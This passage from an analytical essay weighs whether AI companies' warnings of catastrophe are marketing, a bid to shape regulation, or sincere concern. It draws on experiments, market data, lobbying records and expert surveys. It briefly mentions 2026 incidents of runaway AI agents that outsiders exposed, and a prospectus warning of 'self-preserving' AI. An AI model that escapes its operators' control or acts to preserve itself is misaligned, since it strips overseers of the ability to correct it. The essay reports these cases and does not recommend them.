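It isn't very surprising that people who have just read about AI catastrophe think AI is more capable of causing one, and it doesn't mean they think AI would be better at doing their accounts. If the warnings made AI look more powerful in general, ratings of its other abilities should have risen too. There is a hint of this in the first experiment, where the existential items also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, but in the third the effect was smaller and was not statistically significant after the correction. The second experiment asked how powerful people thought AI was, which is closer to the critics' claim, but the article's main text doesn't report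 the result. The items also looked like journalism, and readers might react differently to a warning they knew came from the seller. They might discount it, or they might trust it more because it seemed to go against the seller's interest.

In another experiment, 162 people read a page rating a GPT or Claude model's reasoning, speed and creativity, then used the model (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026). The page described some models as better than they were and others as worse. People's evaluations depended more on what the page had led them to expect than on how the model performed. So if a warning does raise expectations, trying the product may not lower them again. But the page praised models openly, and a warning would have to raise expectations indirectly.

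Wording alone may not change people's opinions of AI much. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared descriptions that made AI sound more or less human and found at most modest immediate effects.

### Do investors and customers pay for danger?

In September 2026, after Anthropic staff had said publicly that AI might kill everyone, Axios asked financial analysts how investors had reacted (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Naveen Sarma of S&P said the question didn't really come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking mainly at revenue. He said the idea of very dangerous models was, if anything, good for AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. He added that this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow",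 the round of investor meetings before a company first sells shares to the public.

Sarma's answer fits the marketing theory less well than Singh's. If investors ignore warnings about the end of civilisation, those warnings don't raise the share price. Singh described how danger could bring in money, but this works best for threats that customers can pay to reduce. A bank that believes models can break into its network may well buy one to find the security flaws first, but it can't buy much protection against human extinction. Altman's joke about the bomb shelter was also about hacking. The case that firms exaggerate for commercial gain is therefore stronger for cyber warnings than for warnings of extinction.

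Other investors disagreed that danger was good for business. Paul Kedrosky told Axios that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their holdings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was much more worried about an operational or security failure, citing CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty update. All these people were giving opinions about investors, and none measured how a warning affected a price.

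Exaggerating danger may work less well on consumers than on investors. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* warns that claims of superiority can backfire with people who are anxious about AI. It recommends presenting AI as highly capable but limited in scope, which is nearly the opposite of warning that AI could take over. Still, most of the money at stake comes from businesses and investors, who may react differently.

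### What market prices can show

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measured how markets reacted to new models, rather than to warnings. It looked at US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Government bonds don't depend on any AI company's profits, so their prices give some evidence of how investors see the wider future. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or expect to die. In a simple model, both faster growth and a greater fear of extinction should therefore push interest rates up.

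Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields, the interest rates that bond prices imply, fell. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases at which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

The result is fairly strong over a short window and weaker over a long one. The fall within 15 trading days either side of a release had a p-value of 0.039 when compared with randomly chosen dates and corrected for testing many bonds. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. A second method, which makes no assumption about how companies time their releases, gave a p-value of 0.080. With 30 days either side, the two methods gave 0.132 and 0.150.

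The direction of the change doesn't suggest that releases frightened investors. In the paper's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (a disaster or a world of unlimited plenty) by about 0.098 points. The paper also discusses explanations compatible with optimism about AI, such as wealthy households putting their gains into safe assets, or faster growth making government debt less risky.

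The study suggests that investors take powerful AI seriously, but it can't show whether a frightening system card influences them beyond the effect of a good benchmark score. Comparing releases with and without a warning would be a better test. The results would still be hard to interpret, because companies only began warning regularly about their models' biological abilities in mid-2025, so the comparison would partly be between early models and late ones.

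*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* and found that the price of exposure to AI-risk news varied with the type of risk. The study covers news from all sources, so it doesn't isolate what companies say about their own products.

Anthropic's stock market listing looks like a more direct test. Its October 2026 prospectus warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and listed this among the threats to its business, along with public opposition to data centres (TechRadar, *Anthropic’s $2 trillion IPO warns of ‘self-preserving’ AI and data center backlash*). When trading began on 19 November, the shares rose 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). They later fell 8.5% in a day, cutting the company's value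 from $1.76 trillion to $1.61 trillion. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* argued that such a warning does a company no harm when it lists, and helps to create a buzz.

Neither the rise nor the fall shows what effect the warning had. Anthropic had been saying similar things for years, and investors were also reading about its revenue, losses and need for computing power. The warning was also not entirely voluntary, since American law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, and their lawyers have good reason to leave nothing out. Some buyers may have believed the warning. Kedrosky said in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that the shares felt like the last plane out of Saigon, a final chance to make money before something worse happened.

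### ChatGPT as the simpler explanation

The marketing theory probably seems plausible mainly because warnings and investment grew together. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 amount. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and think ChatGPT explains it better. The chatbot's success brought in money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

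The timing fits this explanation, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the two open letters followed in March and May 2023. The explanation also relies only on causes that nobody disputes. Warnings may still have had some effect, since a company could have raised most of its money because of ChatGPT and a little more because its chief executive sounded frightened. But anyone who claims this extra effect needs more evidence than warnings and investment rising together, and so far the critics haven't produced much. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, which readers can do without trusting him.

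### Do the companies do it on purpose?

The evidence of intent is mostly about timing. Within a fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to list their shares, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said that calls for caution later in the year seemed designed to please investors before the listings (Associated Press, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

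These companies release models and issue warnings so often that some will coincide with a fundraising round by chance. Historians of the tobacco industry eventually obtained internal memos in which executives discussed spreading doubt. Neither Rolfes nor Kayser-Bril cites similar evidence for AI, and Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed the narrative working than planned it in a secret meeting. Altman knows how AI companies sell their products, but he was accusing a competitor. He has also issued extinction warnings himself, so he is badly placed to treat such warnings as a sales technique.

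A sincere warning can still work as advertising. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a discussion of this among editors of the American site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec thought that many executives and researchers were probably worried, but that their warnings also signalled to investors how advanced the technology was. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents looked more like companies losing track of what their models were doing than like polished publicity.

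The dates of the 2026 incidents support O'Kane's point. If companies saw runaway agents as good advertising, they would have had reason to announce the incidents first, but in most cases outsiders made them public first. The marketing theory fits predictions about future models and impressive feats of hacking better, since companies announce those themselves.

### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harm?

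Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" talking about existential risk and giving less priority to dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which is already used to kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he feared a catastrophe, complained that the companies' talk was using up political will that could have gone into preventing one.

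If Shoker is right, company warnings might lead a public body to overestimate the chance of extinction and pay too little attention to surveillance or faulty decisions about welfare payments.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test for this kind of distraction and mostly didn't find it. People remained more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever items they had read. In the second experiment, those who read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. It disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants.

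But the critics worry mainly about governments, which have to choose which bills to draft, while a member of the public who reads five headlines does not face that choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the result counts against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also thought distraction would be a risky strategy for a company, because frightened lawmakers might regulate more. A critic could reply that Newsom's veto shows that risk was small, since a company can safely talk about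 catastrophe if the bills about it fail. In a European example from Kayser-Bril, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. This one speech doesn't show that she would have been stricter without the warning.

Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for stirring up the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. A company that wanted to look responsible without provoking a public campaign might therefore choose to talk about extinction. The result also makes it harder to believe that talk of extinction stops people from thinking about anything else.

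### Ordinary boasting raises assessed risk too

A company can inflate the assessed risk without mentioning danger. Assessors infer much of the danger from capability, so they may reason that a model able to do a software engineer's job might also help a criminal break into a network. If a company exaggerates its model's engineering ability to win customers, a panel that believes it will overestimate how much the model could help the criminal. The 75% figure for code written by AI, which the UN panel linked to loss of control, is the kind of productivity boast that could have this effect.

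Overstating what models can do can cause large errors in forecasts. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, and a panel expects serious danger once it reaches a certain length. If a company overstates the current length by a factor of k, the panel will expect the danger 6 × log₂(k) months too early. Reporting twice the true length brings the forecast forward by six months, and reporting four times the true length brings it forward by a year.

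Companies have made false claims about AI to attract money. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over statements about their use of AI. Weiner (2026), a securities lawyer, writes in *Inflated AI claims are under fire* that the regulator accused them of advertising abilities they could not substantiate, including one firm's claim to be the first regulated AI financial adviser. The regulator found that Delphia had told clients it used their data and machine learning to choose investments when it had not. The two firms settled for a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Weiner also cites a count of 51 AI-related shareholder class actions in five years, most of which alleged that a company had exaggerated or misrepresented its AI.

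Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, not developers of advanced models, and their claims were not about danger, so the case is only indirect evidence about developers' warnings. It does show that a company can get into legal trouble for exaggerating what its AI can do. A statement that a model "may" be dangerous is much harder to prove false, and investors rarely sue because a company disclosed too many risks. A developer that wanted to sound impressive would therefore run less legal risk with a warning than with a boast, although there is no public evidence that any developer has chosen its words for that reason.

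## The view that firms stress danger to shape the rules

A third group of critics thinks the companies aim their warnings at lawmakers more than at customers. Frightened lawmakers might pass rules that rich companies can afford to follow but small competitors can't. They might also let the companies design the safety tests, on the grounds that nobody else understands the technology. If these critics are right, a company could gain by exaggerating the risk even if its warnings never attracted a customer or an investor.

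### How regulation can help a company

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and get the kind they want. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each established company and costs each customer only a little, so the companies lobby harder than the customers do. Dickinson, a law professor who would rather rely on general laws than write new ones for each technology, expects the largest technology companies to shape AI rules in this way.

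In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors enough.

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer the same $50 million a year for tests, staff and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the rule. A rival with $200 million would spend 25%, which could easily put it out of business.

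The large company still has to win enough of the rival's customers to cover its own $50 million. If it makes 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, taking over all of the rival's business adds $60 million a year in profit, for a net gain of $10 million. Taking over only half adds $30 million, for a net loss of $20 million. The strategy works better against many small rivals. With five of that size, the large company breaks even once it takes about 17% of their combined sales.

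Companies that want such a rule rarely admit that they want to hurt competitors. Bruce Yandle, another American economist, explained in 1983 why they don't have to, using the example of laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers gained because people couldn't buy liquor legally on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers could profit without arguing for them. In the AI version, researchers who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. The comparison is a little loose, because the head of an AI company can fear a catastrophe and also profit from the rules.

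### The accusation against the AI companies

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as fear-mongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex."

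Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who champions open models, made a similar charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also pointed to people who could make money by helping AI companies comply with new laws. But Ng thought any particular person's motives were hard to guess, and said he preferred to argue about a policy's effects.

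Open-weight developers have good reason to worry about some safety rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that they often can't monitor how people use their models. A law requiring monitoring would be routine for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but close to a ban for one that publishes the weights. But Ball also notes that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. A company that asks for stricter rules on open models could therefore be attacking a competitor or responding to a real danger, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the request alone. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their added risks.

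Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, also told the Associated Press that the leading companies were "creating a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. He thought the largest developers could block smaller ones even without a law, by looking like the safest bet to investors, chipmakers and the technology companies that sell computing power.

The people who make this accusation have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Ng declares his support for open source in the same letter. A company that wants no rules can claim that any rule protects established firms from competition. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some companies' complaints about regulatory capture, and lists statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its examples.

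### Most experts feared weak rules

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies influence American policy. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count as capture.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers then sorted the answers independently.

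Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes steering officials towards some harms and away from others, and offering a company's own safety policy as a model for the law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

Most of the experts worried that the companies would end up with weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $50 million rule would indeed add only 5% to that cost. The other said that developers weren't yet trying to keep competitors out because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason is out of date, since investors have now valued Anthropic at more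 than a trillion dollars.

Another expert suggested a cheaper way to use the law against competitors. A large company might want lawmakers to require what it already does, so that it has nothing new to pay for and its competitors have to catch up.

The study shows what a small number of well-placed experts believed in early 2024, but it can't show how often lobbying changed a law. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, which makes their public statements a poor guide to what they want.

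Companies don't seem to have much of an advantage in evidence when they make formal submissions to regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to American agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did. This result is reassuring about written comments, but lobbyists can also try to influence officials in meetings.

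### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work itself to hold off regulation. In their account, a developer describes its safety tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, so that lawmakers can rely on its voluntary promise to add safeguards at that point. It also says the science of testing is too young for binding law. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable, and lawmakers continue to put off binding rules.

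Their main examples come from the companies' own submissions. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risk was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Anthropic used the same word in 2024 when commenting on SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risk, and called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google told European officials that privacy-protecting techniques would make it hard to give regulators direct access to its data.

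Yew and Judge describe a way capture could happen more than a case where it did, because they don't show that these arguments changed any legislature's position. They also don't claim that the safety techniques are useless or that the companies are insincere.

The companies also have a reasonable defence. Testing is still immature, as the weak tests and unexplained conclusions in system cards show, and a law that required today's tests could soon be out of date. A test can be good enough to justify a company's precautions but too crude to write into law. But a company that makes this argument can't then cite a low score on the same test as proof that its model is safe.

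Companies that lobby this way have little reason to exaggerate danger. A company that wants lawmakers to wait does better by stressing uncertainty and the quality of its own safeguards, because both tend to make the risk look smaller.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Conrad Stosz used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that runs voluntary tests of some companies' models. He told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from CAISI, which was equipped to provide it. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in an essay that METR could help vet his company's safety practices.

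Stosz now works at Transluce, a private evaluation lab that has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He said many evaluators wanted to work inside the companies, but he wasn't sure they could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. His complaint is more credible because his employer would probably get more work from the arrangement he was questioning.

Yew and Judge compare evaluators with credit rating agencies. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, so the agencies had a reason to give good ratings. Even an AI evaluator that charges no fee has a similar problem if it needs the company it evaluates to keep giving it access.

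The companies can answer that Trump has rejected new rules, so private evaluators may be the only ones available. OpenAI representatives told reporters that the labs needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate. A government agency isn't automatically better, since politicians can cut its budget or tell it what to look for.

The government could also license private evaluators. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market of private regulators under government supervision in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They warned that self-regulation left most of the power with "commercial entities with a conflict of interest". Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that submit to an authorised private overseer get protection from some lawsuits over misuse by customers. Developers could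 still look for the most lenient overseer, so Ball adds safeguards against overseers lowering their standards to compete.

If companies do want to choose their own evaluators, assessors should mainly worry that the evaluations will understate risk, because a company is more likely to choose an evaluator it expects to be gentle than one it expects to be alarmist.

### How the companies have lobbied

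Companies' positions on particular bills are better evidence than opinions about their motives, because a company has to decide whether it can accept a bill's specific terms. The table lists some of the main disputes. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the industry's campaign against SB 1047. Two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles cover disputes over state laws: *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* covers *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* covers a lawsuit in Colorado. The information on election spending comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

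| Measure | On the side of more regulation | On the side of less regulation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | — | Google asked for open-source software to be exempt. A co-founder of Mistral, a French developer, lobbied for an exemption that would have covered it | Yew and Judge; Wei and colleagues |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk, who owns xAI. Anthropic, cautiously, after legislators made changes it had requested | OpenAI, Google and Meta. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open models | Public letters and statements; Yew and Judge; AI Now Institute |
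| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead | Public letters and statements |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | — | xAI sued | Broadband Breakfast |
| Federal pre-emption | Anthropic opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025 | OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025. CCIA, a technology trade group, wants a single national standard | Public letters and statements; Broadband Breakfast |
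| 2026 midterm elections | Public First spent more than $63 million | Leading the Future spent at least $54 million | NDTV Profit |

OpenAI's record is hard to explain by a single motive. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Licensing is the classic way to keep competitors out, so his proposal is probably the best evidence for the view that firms stress danger to get rules that favor them. But he also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which had no licensing scheme. In 2025 Altman agreed at another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By September 2026 he and Amodei were both calling for regulation and for independent tests before release.

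A call for national regulation can also be a way to get weaker rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) reported on a House draft that a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. A company that wanted strong rules everywhere could accept that change, but it would remove most of the bill's benefit to a company that mainly wanted to escape state law.

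Technology money in the midterms went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose funders included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he dropped the second gift after OpenAI's employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI's president therefore helped fund a campaign against regulation in the same year that the company's chief executive called for it.

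Anthropic's part in the spending is easy to overstate. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. The company itself gave millions to a related non-profit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

### Small firms are often exempt

The moat theory does not easily explain why many of these laws and bills spare small companies. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold. A failed Utah bill also placed its main duties on companies earning at least $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

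With an exemption like this, the rival with $200 million in revenue pays nothing and the company with $10 billion still pays $50 million, so the law would be a poor way to hold back startups. It could still hurt a medium-sized competitor, because a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would have to spend 10% of it, and that prospect might discourage some companies from growing. But $50 million is probably far too high a figure for laws that mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and report accidents.

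The largest technology companies have also mostly not acted as the theory predicts. Google and Meta earn far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, so they can more easily absorb the fixed cost of complying with expensive rules and should support such rules most strongly. Both opposed SB 1047. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If he is right, a large company that wanted to drive out small ones should welcome different rules in every state, but CCIA, which represents technology companies in Washington, is trying to get rid of them.

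A defender of the moat theory could reply that these companies opposed the bills because the exemptions had removed the advantage. That may be true, but companies that dislike paying to comply with rules have more reason to play danger down than to exaggerate it. Large companies can also gain from looser rules. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* argues that under a proposal to relax European data rules, small companies would struggle to document vaguely defined safeguards while dominant ones processed sensitive data at scale.

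### How to tell capture from sincere concern

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motive. A company that fears a catastrophe wants its competitors to follow the same rules, because otherwise it loses customers to whoever takes the fewest precautions, but a company that wants to hurt its competitors asks for the same thing. Companies can also have innocent commercial reasons to want rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable safety standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation, because the standards commit each company to do its share.

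The details a company fights over are more informative. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would resist exemptions for small developers, even those whose models pose little danger, and would favour fixed costs and licences. A company that simply disliked regulation would accept the exemptions and try to weaken everything else. A company that was sincerely worried would support duties beyond what it already did, let someone else choose its evaluators, and ask for the same things in private meetings as in public.

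Judged this way, Google and Meta look like companies that dislike regulation. Anthropic comes closest to the sincere pattern, because it has backed laws that bind it and spare startups. But endorsing SB 53 was a fairly small concession, since Anthropic already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires. Its requests on SB 1047 also count against the sincere reading. In 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for advanced models and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Neither change would have hurt a smaller competitor, and both made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic.

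## The view that the warnings are mostly sincere

AI executives may warn about catastrophe simply because they think one could happen. The American blogger Scott Alexander defends this explanation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) and calls the theories about marketing, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to a large AI company are just as worried as the companies' own people. He also argues that the leaders giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" ways to make money.

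### Are outside experts just as worried?

Alexander relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

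AI Impacts asked them how likely AI progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. So Alexander reports the main result correctly. But the question also covers a permanent loss of human power, so the answers aren't estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

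With a response rate of 10%, worried researchers could be over-represented. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the field would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would still be about 26%. A bias that large seems unlikely, since the survey's name, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, doesn't mention danger (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

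The wording of the questions may matter more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the extinction question in the 2023 survey encouraged alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group asks about several topics in more than one way because answers depend on the wording. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. If such similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart, an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is very rough.

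Alexander's claim is also a comparison, which the survey can't test because staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) does compare groups. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Academics were thus slightly more worried than people in industry, as Alexander would expect, but only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the gap means little. Both groups leaned towards thinking the risks overstated, though 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

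Outside experts seem to disagree more with the people who run the leading companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and others. The median expert surveyed expects much less progress than the company leaders do, according to Portfolio. The leaders may know something from their unreleased models, or they may be too impressed by their own work.

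Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about disinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents considered disinformation a substantial or extreme concern.

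Risk estimates also depend on the definition of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in an MIT study judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But they counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and some of them worked in industry. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

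So serious concern about catastrophe is common among people with no AI product to sell. It is much less clear whether they are as worried as the companies' leaders.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander links to a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Dario Amodei took part, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on those dangers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed at the time, and according to Alexander, Amodei didn't work in the technology industry.

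Amodei clearly didn't take up the subject to sell Anthropic's products. The record is weaker support for Alexander's claim that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" in those days. It shows a conversation about one non-profit's strategy, not a public forecast, and people can spend hours discussing how to respond to a danger without agreeing on how large it is.

Alexander's later examples are closer to what Amodei says now. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped the growing number of AI organisations could cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to executives that a coalition of labs might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. In September 2026 Amodei again called for companies to coordinate, this time on slowing down. But OpenAI's leaders evidently did not all have the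 same priorities. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now the company's president, had kept asking how it could raise more money and win.

Altman has been less consistent. He warned about superhuman AI in 2015, but said in a late 2023 interview that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. By September 2026 he agreed with Amodei about slowing down. If Altman had mainly used the fear of extinction to raise money, it would be odd for him to play it down while OpenAI was attracting billions. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have found that investors and customers preferred optimism.

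### Leaders who dismiss the danger

Other technology executives have long dismissed the danger. In a 2016 interview, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level. In a New Yorker profile the same year, Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia sold chips to nearly every AI company, so Huang had as much to gain as anyone from making AI sound powerful.

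In Zuckerberg's case, there is some evidence of a motive. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook might harm the world.

This disagreement is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence about any one company, because fear could be good for Anthropic's image and bad for Meta's. The pattern among individuals is more helpful, since having an AI company to promote doesn't predict how worried someone is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the risk, with Amodei at 10–25%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs an AI company, below 0.01%. The highest estimates, above 95%, come from Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, neither of whom runs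 an AI company.

### Would exaggerating the danger be stupid?

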